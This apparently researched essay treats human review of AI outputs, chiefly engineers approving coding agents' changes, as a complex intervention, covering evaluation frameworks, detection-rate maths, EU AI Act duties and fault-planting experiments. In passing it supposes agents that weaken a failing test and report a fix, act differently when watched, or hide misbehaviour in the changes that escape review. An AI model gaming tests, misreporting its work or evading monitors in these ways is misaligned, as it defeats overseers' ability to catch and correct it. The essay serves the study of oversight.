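# Evaluating Human Oversight of AI as a Complex Intervention

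## What human oversight is and what makes an intervention complex

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), particular people are assigned to monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the harm it may do. Examples include a senior radiologist checking the findings of an image-reading program and an engineer reading AI-written code before it goes into a product. Some laws require such oversight, as the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk systems, and many organisations treat it as a final safeguard. How much protection it gives depends on who does the work, what information they have and what pressures they face. Health researchers have long had to evaluate measures that also vary with the people who deliver them, such as stroke units and school smoking programmes. They call these measures complex interventions, and since 2000 they have built up guidance on how to evaluate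 them.

### The forms of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition that came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has given somebody the role and trained them for it, so a user who happens to notice a mistake is not exercising oversight. The people in the role monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for action. They are effective to the extent that they reduce the likelihood and severity of harm, which a signature on every file does not show.

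Oversight can fail at either monitoring or intervention. To monitor well, people need to have the relevant information, notice what matters in it, and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness, and an available action with acceptable drawbacks. For example, an engineer may recognize that a change is wrong but lack the power to delay a release.

Review is the part of oversight in which a person examines an AI system's output or proposed action and accepts, changes, stops or escalates it. Its form depends on when the person intervenes. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare approval to a gate and live monitoring to a switch. With a gate, the process cannot produce its result until the person contributes something, so work stops if the reviewer is absent. With a switch, the system continues unless the person interrupts it, which means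 that everything goes through when nobody is watching. In a later audit, someone examines logs or past decisions and corrects how the system will behave in future, too late to change the decisions already made. Elapsed time alone does not determine the form of review. If an organisation holds all of the day's decisions until a reviewer checks them in the evening, the reviewer can still stop a bad one, and Baum and Laux do not class this with after-the-fact review.

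The term "gate" describes only a person's causal position, so a gate may be less safe than it sounds. A mandatory sign-off is a gate even when the person signs without reading. Baum and Laux also separate causal position from how a reviewer reaches a judgement. Two reviewers at identical gates may differ in whether they form a view independently of the machine or through what it shows them, and the value of a second check often depends on this difference.

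Software development provides a simple example of approval. A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task in ordinary language, reads the existing code, edits files, runs tests and proposes a change. Suppose a company uses several of these agents, and an engineer must approve each change before it enters the company's main code.

That engineer may face either honest errors or misaligned behaviour. In an honest error, the agent attempts the task but gets something wrong, such as misreading a date format. In misaligned behaviour, the agent acts against what developers or users intend, possibly while appearing to comply. For example, an agent told to repair a failing function might instead weaken the test that exposes the failure and describe the result as a repair. Such behaviour may be rare, so that an engineer approves hundreds of changes without meeting a case and gets no practice at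 spotting one. It may also be hidden by an explanation that draws attention away from the relevant lines. The agent may also behave differently when watched, if it can pick up signs of which changes people read closely. In *Realist Evaluation*, Pawson and Tilley (2004) describe a human parallel in town-centre security cameras, which worried troublemakers until they learned the cameras' range and how slowly the police came. Some youths then staged mock fights to waste police time. Ordinary bugs do not adapt in this way, so an engineer's record of catching them is weak evidence of how well they would catch misaligned behaviour.

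### What makes an intervention complex

The UK Medical Research Council, a public funder of health research, issued its first framework for complex interventions in 2000. The current version is *A new framework for developing and evaluating complex interventions* (Skivington, Matthews and colleagues, 2021). An intervention may be complex because of its own properties: how many components it has, how many behaviours it targets, how much skill it requires of those who deliver and receive it, how many groups or organisational levels it involves, and how much local variation it permits. It may also be complex because of how it interacts with its context, meaning any feature of the circumstances in which people devise, deliver and evaluate it. In one programme of breastfeeding support groups, for example, breastfeeding rates rose in some localities and fell in others, so an average across all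 of them would have described none of them well. Staff morale and the suitability of premises helped to explain the difference.

Approval of coding agents' changes meets both criteria, which is easier to see when the arrangement is broken into its components. *Preventing and approaching crises for frail community-dwelling patients through innovative care (PRACTIC)* (Dalbak, Væringstad and colleagues, 2025) lists each component of a Norwegian home-care programme with the people involved and the time it takes, and separates the core of the programme from the training and meetings that help staff carry it out. The same layout suits the coding example.

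| Component | What it consists of | Who delivers it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | A rule that sends changes to an engineer | Staff who run the development tools |
| Material | The changed lines, the agent's explanation, test results | The coding agent and the testing software |
| Examination | Reading the change, comparing it with the task, perhaps running it | The reviewing engineer |
| Decision | Approving, amending, rejecting or escalating | The reviewing engineer |
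| Follow-up | Handling escalated changes, telling reviewers what they missed | Security staff and team leads |
| Support for review | Training, written guidance, time set aside | Managers |

The setting includes the number of changes waiting, the engineer's knowledge of that part of the code, her authority to refuse, what her employer rewards, and how rare faults are. The same rule would probably have different effects on a team that approves ten changes a week to code its members wrote and a team that approves three hundred a week to code its members have never seen.

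The agent also produces some of the material the engineer uses to judge it. This makes the example somewhat different from most health interventions, such as drugs, which don't produce the case notes used to assess them.

### Phases, core elements and perspectives

Skivington and colleagues divide research on a complex intervention into four phases. Researchers first develop an intervention or identify an existing one. They then test whether the intervention and the planned study are feasible, using criteria fixed in advance. In the third phase they evaluate the intervention, and in the fourth, implementation, they work to get a useful intervention into routine practice. Research can start at any phase, and researchers can repeat a phase, return to an earlier one or stop.

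Code approval would usually count as an identified intervention, since engineers reviewed one another's changes long before coding agents existed. In a cautionary example from the framework, researchers examined the English health service's diabetes prevention programme, which was already running, and found no explicit theoretical basis, no model of how it was supposed to work, and therefore no clear reason for including its parts. Researchers studying an existing review process may likewise have to start by writing down the reasoning its designers left unstated.

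Six core elements run through all the phases:

- context
- programme theory, a written account of how the intervention should produce its effect and under what conditions
- stakeholders, the people who deliver the intervention, are its targets or otherwise have an interest in it
- the key uncertainties that remain
- refinement of the intervention as evidence comes in
- economic considerations, meaning the resources used and the consequences obtained, compared with the alternatives

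In the coding example, a first programme theory might be that the engineer compares the change with the task, finds evidence beyond what the agent selected for her, notices a mismatch and refuses the change, and that her refusal holds. To notice the mismatch, she needs time and enough knowledge of the code. Her refusal holds only if nobody can get the change through without her approval. Writing out the steps also exposes uncertainties. Perhaps engineers rarely look beyond the agent's explanation, in which case the second step seldom happens and the later steps have little evidence to draw on. The economic considerations include engineers' hours and the delay to sound changes, as well as the harm prevented.

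Researchers can study human oversight from four overlapping perspectives. An efficacy study measures whether engineers can catch faults under ideal conditions, such as in a quiet room with ample time. An effectiveness study measures whether they catch faults in their normal work. A theory-based study examines which circumstances make review succeed and how. A systems study examines how the intervention and its surroundings adapt to each other. For example, developers might give agents riskier tasks because they know somebody will check the result.

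Earlier versions of the guidance had a narrower aim. *Framework for design and evaluation of complex interventions to improve health* (Campbell, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2000) centred on randomised trials. It set out stages like those of drug development: theory, modelling, an exploratory trial, a main trial and long-term surveillance, though it allowed for moving back and forth between them. *Developing and evaluating complex interventions* (Craig, Dieppe and colleagues, 2008) followed the drug development model less closely, gave more room to study designs other than randomised trials, and accepted that an intervention may work best when people tailor it to local circumstances. The full report of the 2021 revision, *Framework for the development and evaluation of complex interventions* (Skivington, Matthews and colleagues, 2021), extended the definition of complexity to include an intervention's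 interaction with its context, and added the four perspectives and the six core elements. It also dropped the assumption that the chief goal of every evaluation is an unbiased estimate of effectiveness.

Experts disagreed about that last step at a 2018 workshop of 36 participants, which *Framework for the development and evaluation of complex interventions* summarises. Some wanted to abolish effect sizes and treat better theory as an end in itself. Others insisted that an evaluation has to establish whether the intervention works, and some warned that unless a main outcome was fixed in advance, researchers could pick whichever measure had improved most. Participants generally agreed that asking "does it work?" is not enough on its own. The risk of picking a favourable measure seems especially relevant to review of AI systems, where the organisation that runs the review may also want to report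 that the system is safe. The 2021 framework makes the choice depend on the problem, and still recommends a randomised trial when an unbiased estimate of effect is needed.

### Process evaluation

A trial of approval might find no difference in the number of harmful changes that reach the main code. The engineers may have skipped the review, or they may have done it faithfully to no effect. These explanations call for different remedies, and evaluators cannot tell which is right from the outcome figures alone. A process evaluation, a study that usually runs beside a trial, is meant to help them find out. *Process evaluation of complex interventions* (Moore, Audrey and colleagues, 2015) organises such a study around implementation, mechanisms of impact, and context.

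Implementation covers what people delivered and how. Fidelity is the degree to which they delivered the intervention as designed, and it needs its own measures. Dose is how much they delivered, which in the coding example might be minutes spent reading each change. Reach is whether the intervention comes into contact with its intended targets. For review, it is the share of relevant AI outputs or actions that go to a reviewer. If an agent can alter a running system without first proposing the change, even an excellent reviewer has no chance to object. Moore and colleagues distinguish adaptations that fit an intervention to its setting from changes that undermine it. An engineer who spends less time on spelling corrections and more on password handling has probably adapted the review, while one who approves whatever passes the automated tests has undermined it.

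Mechanisms of impact are the causal steps between what people deliver and what changes. When an engineer approves code, several mechanisms could operate. She may produce independent evidence by running the program on cases the agent did not try. She may act as a second reader who notices what looks odd. Or the prospect of her review may change how colleagues write tasks for the agents, a benefit that a count of her refusals would miss. Craig and colleagues describe a mechanism that failed partway, in a trial of educational visits meant to align family doctors' prescribing with guidelines. The doctors liked the visits and remembered the guidelines well, but their prescribing hardly changed because patients' preferences and local hospital policy constrained it. Similarly, a reviewer may be satisfied and well trained, but other constraints may keep her from changing much.

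The remaining part, context, is anything outside the intervention that helps or hinders its delivery or effects. The same delivery can have different effects in different places. For example, an hour of careful reading by an engineer who knows the payment system is more useful than an hour of careful reading by a newcomer, even though the recorded time would be the same.

Craig and colleagues state explicitly that process evaluation does not replace the measurement of outcomes. A process evaluation could show that engineers were diligent and spent a long time reading without showing whether they caught any problems.

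### What works, for whom and in which circumstances

Pawson and Tilley put context and mechanism at the centre of evaluation in their 1997 book *Realistic Evaluation*, well before the Medical Research Council did. They ask what works for whom, in what circumstances, in what respects and how, instead of simply whether a programme works, because most programmes act through the choices of the people involved. In their example, fluoride in the water supply protects the teeth of anyone who swallows it, while advice to brush twice a day protects only those who hear it, accept it and act on it. An approval rule resembles the advice because it gives an engineer an opportunity and an instruction, and any protection comes from what she does with them.

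One measure can therefore set off several mechanisms, some of them harmful. A school breakfast club may help because children are no longer hungry, because it gets them to school on time, or because teachers and parents talk there. It may also give children a place to plan misbehaviour. Which of these happens depends on the context, so realist evaluation uses a combination of context, mechanism and outcome as its unit of analysis. In the coding example, one such combination would be that engineers who know the code and have time to spare (context) test the agent's claims for themselves (mechanism) and refuse more faulty changes (outcome). Another hypothesis would be that engineers with a long queue treat approval as a formality, and relax their own checks because the process includes a reviewer.

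A realist evaluation compares such combinations within a programme or across its sites, whereas a trial compares people who received the programme with people who did not (Wong, Westhorp and colleagues, 2016, *RAMESES II reporting standards for realist evaluations*). *Realist evaluation*, TASO's guide to the method, traces this difference to the 1997 book's objection that experiments with control groups strip out context. The objection is too strong if it means that trials are useless here. Without some comparison, an evaluator who finds that unhurried engineers refuse more faulty changes cannot easily tell whether the extra time helped or the company gives its best engineers more time. The 2021 framework allows for both methods, since a trial can include a process evaluation with realist questions.

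### Detection rate and false alarm rate

Any study of review needs a way to score how well reviewers perform. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until they seem strong enough to justify stepping in. Two proportions describe the results. The detection rate is the share of faulty items that reviewers identify as faulty, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items that they identify as faulty.

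A reviewer can raise the detection rate without getting any better at telling faulty changes from sound ones. In the extreme case, an engineer who objects to every change has a detection rate and a false alarm rate of 100%. Less extreme cases are harder to spot. Suppose that agents propose 1,000 changes, of which 20 are faulty and 980 sound, and that an engineer flags 10 of the faulty ones and 98 of the sound ones. After a stern memo about safety, she also flags a random half of the changes she would have let pass. On average, she will now catch 5 of the 10 faulty changes she used to miss, which raises her detection rate from 50% to 75%, but she will also flag another 441 sound changes.

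Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell faulty items from sound ones from her readiness to object. The usual measure of this ability is d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. This measure assumes that the strength of her suspicion is normally distributed, with equal spread for faulty and sound items. The table compares the engineer's starting point with three ways of reaching a detection rate of 75%.

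| How the engineer works | Faulty flagged (of 20) | Sound flagged (of 980) | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 98 | 50% | 10% | 1.28 |
| Flags half of the rest at random | 15 | 539 | 75% | 55% | 0.55 |
| Same evidence, lower threshold | 15 | about 266 | 75% | 27% | 1.28 |
| Better evidence | 15 | 98 | 75% | 10% | 1.96 |

If a study reported only detection rates, the last three rows would look equally successful, even though only the engineer with better evidence has become better at telling faulty changes from sound ones. Lowering the threshold for objecting can still be reasonable where a missed fault would be disastrous, but it causes delay and takes up engineers' time, and when faults are rare, each one caught requires many objections. Even the engineer in the last row raises 113 objections to catch 15 faulty changes. If only 2 changes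 in 1,000 were faulty, she would raise roughly 100 objections at the same detection and false-alarm rates, and one or two of them would be right.

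## The case for and against judging oversight as an intervention

If the protection that review gives depends on the engineer and her team as well as on the coding agent, nobody can measure it by inspecting the AI system alone. Compliance checks still focus on the system's features and the organisation's paperwork, and there are some good reasons for that.

### The argument for evaluation

The argument for treating oversight as a complex intervention comes from several authors. Put together, it runs as follows:

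1. Human oversight exists to reduce risk, so it is effective to the extent that it does so.
2. It reduces risk only if the person in the role is able to intervene, knows enough, controls her own actions and means to do the job properly.
3. Whether she meets those conditions depends on her and her workplace as well as on the AI system.
4. When a measure's effect depends on people and setting in this way, evaluators need to find out what people delivered, how it worked and in what setting, as well as what it achieved.
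5. Inspecting the system and its paperwork does not reveal these things.
6. Therefore, anyone who claims that review gives a certain amount of protection needs evidence from review at work in a stated setting.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue for the claims about the purpose of oversight, the conditions for it and what they depend on. The claim about how to evaluate such measures is the Medical Research Council's. The doubts about inspection come mainly from Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, and from Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*

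Loy and Bantry-White (2026), in *Evaluating AI in Social Programs*, a paper from University College Cork, have already applied the Medical Research Council's framework to AI. They write about social services, and they find the framework promising but think it neglects how AI systems and professional practice shape each other. They add six dimensions to it:

- anticipating uncertain impacts during design
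- ethical considerations such as transparency and equity
- continuous evaluation of impact
- design together with stakeholders
- attention to how AI reshapes professional roles
- a broader idea of adherence that includes adaptation and resistance

The broader idea of adherence seems especially useful for review, since an engineer may have good reason to depart from a poor review procedure. But Loy and Bantry-White discuss professional work that uses AI, not human review as a safeguard, and their proposal is conceptual. It supports applying the framework to AI but does not show that doing so would help organisations judge oversight better.

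A defender of current compliance practice could accept most of the six steps. Few people would deny that an exhausted reviewer misses more than a rested one. The dispute is mostly about how much inspection can reveal and whether better evidence is worth the resources needed to gather it.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues define an effective overseer as one who meets four conditions. She has *causal power* if she can make a real difference to the system or its effects, which she can't do if her stop button is broken. She has *epistemic access* if she knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. She has *self-control* if she can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be unable to stay focused if nothing ever happens. She has *fitting intentions*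 if she means to reduce risk while giving suitable weight to other people's interests. A personnel manager who must prevent unfair rejections but also invite only the best-scoring candidates may neglect the first duty because of the second.

On this account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. An organisation that gives someone the oversight role without the means to perform it therefore cannot fairly blame her for what she fails to catch.

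Sterz and colleagues also list sixteen factors that help or hinder an overseer. Five concern the system's technical design, such as intervention options and understandable outputs. Six concern the person, such as training and exhaustion, and five concern the person's surroundings, such as time pressure. In their table, the technical factors affect only two of the four conditions, causal power and epistemic access. If the table is right, even a perfect inspection of the system would leave the other two, self-control and fitting intentions, unexamined.

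However, the table is a set of reasoned suggestions, and Sterz and colleagues say parts of it need considerable empirical research. The number of factors under each heading does not show how much that heading matters, and some factors could work in either direction. For example, overseers may pay closer attention if they have to explain their decisions. But if they have to file a report only when they override the system, they may let a doubtful output pass to avoid the report.

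### From conditions to a chain of factors

The four conditions describe what an overseer needs, but they don't give an amount of protection. For that, it helps to follow a misaligned act through the review process. Somebody has to see it, carry out the review as designed, recognise the problem and then stop the act:

**share of misaligned acts stopped = reach × fidelity × detection × action**

Each factor is conditional on the one before. Fidelity is the share of acts reaching a reviewer that are reviewed as designed, detection is the share of those reviewed acts that are recognised as misaligned, and action is the share of recognised acts that are stopped. The example below uses invented values to follow 1,000 misaligned acts by coding agents.

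| Factor | What has to happen | Value | Acts left of 1,000 | Conditions most involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | The act comes before an engineer | 0.9 | 900 | Causal power, epistemic access |
| Fidelity | She reviews it as designed | 0.5 | 450 | Self-control, fitting intentions |
| Detection | She recognises that something is wrong | 0.6 | 270 | Epistemic access |
| Action | She objects and her objection holds | 0.8 | 216 | Causal power, fitting intentions |

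Review stops only 21.6% of the acts, although none of the four values looks disastrous on its own. The company might consider training engineers to spot misbehaviour, protecting their time so that they do more reviews properly, or sending every change to review without hiring anyone.

| Change | Reach | Fidelity | Detection | Action | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 21.6% |
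| Training raises detection | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 32.4% |
| Protected time raises fidelity | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 38.9% |
| Full reach lowers fidelity | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 19.2% |

In this example, protected time does more good than training. Even if training made detection perfect, review would stop only 36% of the acts, because engineers would still skim half of what they saw. Sending everything to review helps only if fidelity stays above 0.45, so it makes matters worse if the extra work lowers fidelity to 0.4.

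The formula is easy to misuse when its numbers come from different sources. Suppose a company plants faults in its engineers' ordinary work and finds that they catch 30%. If the engineers skim half of their reviews, the 30% already includes the effect of skimming, so multiplying it by a fidelity of 0.5 would count that effect twice. The 0.6 in the table applies only to reviews that engineers carry out as designed.

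Averages across teams can also mislead. Suppose half of the acts that reach review go to a team that knows the code, with fidelity and detection both at 0.9, and the other half go to an overloaded team with fidelity at 0.1 and detection at 0.3. The simple averages are 0.5 and 0.6, the same as in the table, so the formula again gives 21.6%. The true share is 30.2%, because the team that is better at detection does most of the proper reviews. An evaluator would need to measure detection among the proper reviews, where it is 0.84, or calculate each team's result separately.

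The chain also assumes that a skimmed review stops nothing. If engineers recognised 10% of the acts they skimmed and acted on them just as often, the total would rise from 21.6% to 25.2%. It also ignores false alarms and any effect that the prospect of review has on behaviour. Reach has to refer to misaligned acts in particular, because a company may send 95% of all changes to review, but an agent trying to avoid notice could place its misbehaviour in the other 5%.

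### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act divides the work of oversight between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. Article 14, which Langer and colleagues reprint in full, obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must come to the deployer in a form that enables overseers to:

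- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

The provider builds some of the measures into the system and specifies others for the deployer to carry out. Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions, including for law enforcement where the rule is disproportionate under the law.

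According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months in most cases. They can decide how to organise their staff to carry out the oversight measures the provider has specified.

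Neither article applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* specifies that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain both articles. Software development is not one of the listed uses, so the company with the coding agents would usually have neither duty.

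The Act sets no minimum detection rate for overseers, but it requires oversight to be effective. Providers that follow an official harmonised standard will be presumed to comply. By October 2026 only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. Sterz and colleagues point out that courts will still have to decide in disputed cases whether the measures are effective. A judge could therefore ask for evidence that overseers catch problems, even though the Act does not tell companies to collect it.

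### The case for checking the system

An assessor can establish before a sale whether a system produces legible outputs, records what it does and stops on command. These properties hold wherever a customer installs the system, and buyers and regulators can compare them across products. A provider usually cannot know who will oversee its system in five years, how tired they will be or whether their manager will back them. It seems fair to hold the provider responsible for what it controls, and the AI Act's division of duties largely does so.

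The rest of oversight also depends on these features. If a stop control fails, action in the chain can fall to zero, however alert the engineer is. Logs let an investigator reconstruct what happened, and evaluators would need them to work out reach and fidelity. Such checks are relatively cheap and give companies some certainty about what the law requires. Langer and colleagues worry that without concrete standards, small businesses with no compliance department may hold back from using AI.

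*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the Act's requirements into smaller ones and links each to an established source and a concrete check, so that assessors in different countries can do comparable work. It sorts the checks into *controls*, which concern processes, documents and safeguards, and *tests*, which measure how something behaves under specified conditions. Neither kind ranks above the other, since controls provide accountability and tests provide empirical evidence.

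All seven of Buscemi and colleagues' checks for human agency and oversight are controls. One confirms that a human operator can take over at any time, another assesses whether operators are able to supervise and intervene, and a third covers tamper-evident logs. The others cover organisational governance and users' consent, preferences and ability to opt out. The checks for technical robustness, by contrast, include stress tests, deliberate fault injection and simulated attacks. An assessor who followed the list would inject faults to test whether the system withstands them, but would not test whether the overseer notices them. Buscemi and colleagues do not present their mapping as exhaustive, so assessors could add such a test.

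Checking that an override exists may not show whether staff can use it in practice. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a system that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. The system would have passed such a check because advisers had the authority to change the category. But they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to change it, and some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes.

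*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) argues that compliance with Article 14 is hard to judge from outside. The article requires that a person actually be able to understand and override the system. Outsiders can observe procedure, such as whether the company assigned and trained someone, but procedure is a poor proxy for that ability. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but Langer and colleagues make a similar point about checklists. An auditor can confirm on a checklist that overseers have learned about automation bias, but those overseers may still rely too heavily on the system.

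Langer and colleagues compare checklists with empirical tests, in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while evaluators record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when they should and correctly override poor decisions. Such tests would measure whether oversight works, which is the law's concern. But they require time and expertise in research with human participants, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues suggest, as one compromise, starting with a checklist and adding empirical tests where the results are not clear enough. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, as it probably would have in Poland. It would be safer to choose which systems to test based on the harm they could cause.

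### Green's critique and the proposal for mandatory trials

Green took the doubts about oversight further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Many restrict fully automated decisions or require that officials keep their discretion. Green argues that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. They defer to bad advice and override good advice, and explanations or training do not reliably help. Policies that rely on human oversight can therefore do harm by making a flawed algorithm look acceptable and shifting the blame for the algorithm's errors to frontline staff.

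Green proposes an alternative he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and decide whether to approve it. This would place the burden of proof on the agency, whereas under a typical mandate everyone assumes that the appointed overseer helps.

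A similar idea appeared in The Parliament Magazine, a publication about EU politics, while the AI Act was still a proposal. The article opens with a 2018 crash in the United States in which a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg. The car's operator could take control, but the car alerted her only 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for her to act. The article proposes that the Act require randomised controlled trials, within the existing conformity assessments, to test whether and how people can oversee each high-risk application. It adds that nobody should deploy a system in its current form if oversight cannot prevent the biases the system exhibits or exacerbates.

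The author is very probably Johannes Walter, an economist at the ZEW research institute in Mannheim. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), a policy brief published in February 2023, makes nearly the same recommendations and appears to draw on the same experiment. The brief calls for mandatory tests but, unlike the article, doesn't insist on randomisation. If oversight fails the test, the brief would limit or prohibit the oversight, while the article would hold back the system. The article's remedy seems better for dangerous systems, because removing an ineffective overseer leaves the danger in place. The brief's remedy makes sense where overseers do damage by overruling good recommendations. Walter cites research on American judges which found that following an algorithm's recommendations would have lowered incarceration considerably without reducing public safety.

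Walter's online experiment, run with Biermann and Horton, is also a reason to measure detection and action separately. When participants received a simple explanation of a biased algorithm, more of them identified the bias, but their decisions did not improve on average. Measuring only recognition would have made the explanation look successful. Feedback on past decisions improved both recognition and decisions.

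The simplest form of Walter's proposed test would compare outcomes under human oversight with what would have happened had nobody intervened. This has the advantage of counting both missed errors and needless corrections. But evaluators have to know which decisions were right, and they learn little if misbehaviour is rare. If 2 in 1,000 changes contain misaligned behaviour, a month of 1,000 reviews offers about two chances to see whether reviewers catch it. The comparison also measures only the overall result, so a company whose oversight failed would not know whether to change its staffing, training or escalation rules. The AI Act as adopted requires neither this test nor a randomised trial.

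### Objections to evaluating oversight this way

A sceptic could complain that "it depends on the context" fits any result, because one can credit the context when reviewers catch a fault and blame it when they miss one. The definition from Sterz and colleagues is open to this complaint because it refers to "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions. They defend the vagueness as essential, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different kinds of knowledge and power. That is reasonable for a definition, but it still allows someone to explain any failure afterwards by saying the overseer's knowledge was not sufficient.

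Evaluators can address this objection by committing to a prediction before the results come in. A company might predict that engineers who wrote the surrounding code and have twenty minutes per change will detect at least 60% of planted misbehaviour, with false alarms on no more than 10% of sound changes, while engineers with a long queue will detect less than 30%. If both groups detect 40%, the prediction was wrong and the company has learned that time and familiarity matter less than it thought. Evaluators also have to keep their predictions few. Even with only two levels each, the sixteen factors would produce 65,536 combinations, and an evaluator free to search through them would always find one that seemed to explain a failure. The objection therefore holds against evaluators who choose their explanations afterwards. A version of it also applies to checklists. Langer and colleagues warn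 that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and auditors might accept justifications invented in hindsight.

A more practical worry is that trials are slow. A year-long trial may end up measuring how well people reviewed a model that the company no longer uses, and Langer and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether to test again after each update or change of staff. But an update need not affect every part of the chain equally. Whether changes reach an engineer, how long her queue is and whether a manager respects her refusal depend largely on the organisation, and the company can track them continuously from its records. Detection depends more on the model. If a new agent's misbehaviour were subtler and detection fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the share stopped would fall from 21.6% to 10.8%, and a short test with planted faults might be enough to reveal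 the drop in detection.

This reply works only in part, because a new model can also change how people review. According to Sterz and colleagues, automation bias is especially likely when a system performs reliably, since it is then rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere. A better agent could therefore lower fidelity even if the engineer's instructions stay the same. Trials are slow, but so is standard-setting. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. According to the European Parliament briefing, the standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025.

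The strongest objection is that some properties of a model may matter more than anything about the setting. Suppose one agent misbehaves in 100 of every 10,000 acts and another in 1. Excellent review that stops 80% of the first agent's misaligned acts still lets 20 through, while mediocre review that stops 21.6% of the second agent's lets through fewer than one on average. A company with this choice should pick the better agent first and improve its review later. The EDPS report similarly argues that oversight should complement a sound system and cannot make up for a defective one. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe cancer treatments in some cases. The providers assumed that doctors would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time or the understanding to challenge the system with confidence.

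How much the model matters relative to review depends on the numbers, though. If the better agent misbehaved in 50 of every 10,000 acts and the worse agent in 100, mediocre review of the better agent would miss about 39, while excellent review of the worse agent would miss 20. The quality of review would then matter more than a twofold difference between models. To find out which matters more in its own case, a company would have to vary both the model and the setting, which requires evaluating review. The rate of misbehaviour is also hard to know in advance when it is rare or the agent hides it, and this uncertainty is a major reason for having reviewers.

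Eventually the setting may hardly matter, because nobody can recognise what the model is doing wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noticed an early form of this problem in industrial control rooms in 1983, according to the EDPS report. Companies install automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. If rested, expert engineers with plenty of time still caught almost nothing the model did wrong, then adding staff or making procedures stricter would not help. The company would need a different model or tighter limits on what the model may do.

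## Experiments that plant faults in AI agents' work

To measure how much of an AI agent's bad work people catch, researchers need to know in advance which work is bad. They usually plant faults, which are known errors or instances of misbehaviour, among the items under review. Some instead use an AI system's real mistakes, after working out the right answers themselves. In several such experiments from 2026, reviewers missed roughly half of the faults, often while confident that they had done well.

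### A coding agent with silent faults

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the example of an engineer approving an agent's code. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Several had stopped checking its work without realising it until something went visibly wrong. In the experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In each task, the agent wrote one function and put it straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass automated checks before they could submit it, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

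The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Each participant received two correct functions, two with a silent fault that the checks missed, and two with a visible failure, where the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. The tasks came in two rounds of three, and participants saw the results of their first three solutions before the second round.

In one task, the function was supposed to add up each member's charges and subtract refunds, but the faulty version ignored refunds. A participant could expose the fault by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a total of zero. In another task, the function was supposed to merge overlapping classes in a timetable, but the faulty version also merged classes that ran back to back.

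Participants fixed the silent fault in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). The rate ranged from 1 of 12 for the timetable (8%) to 9 of 12 for the refunds (75%), so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which six faults the researchers chose. Programming skill seems to have helped, since the rate was 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

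Practice may partly explain the improvement in the second round. But one participant said that the first-round results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions" and check more thoroughly. Engineers rarely get such a hint at work, so the first-round figure probably better reflects how unsuspecting reviewers perform.

### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

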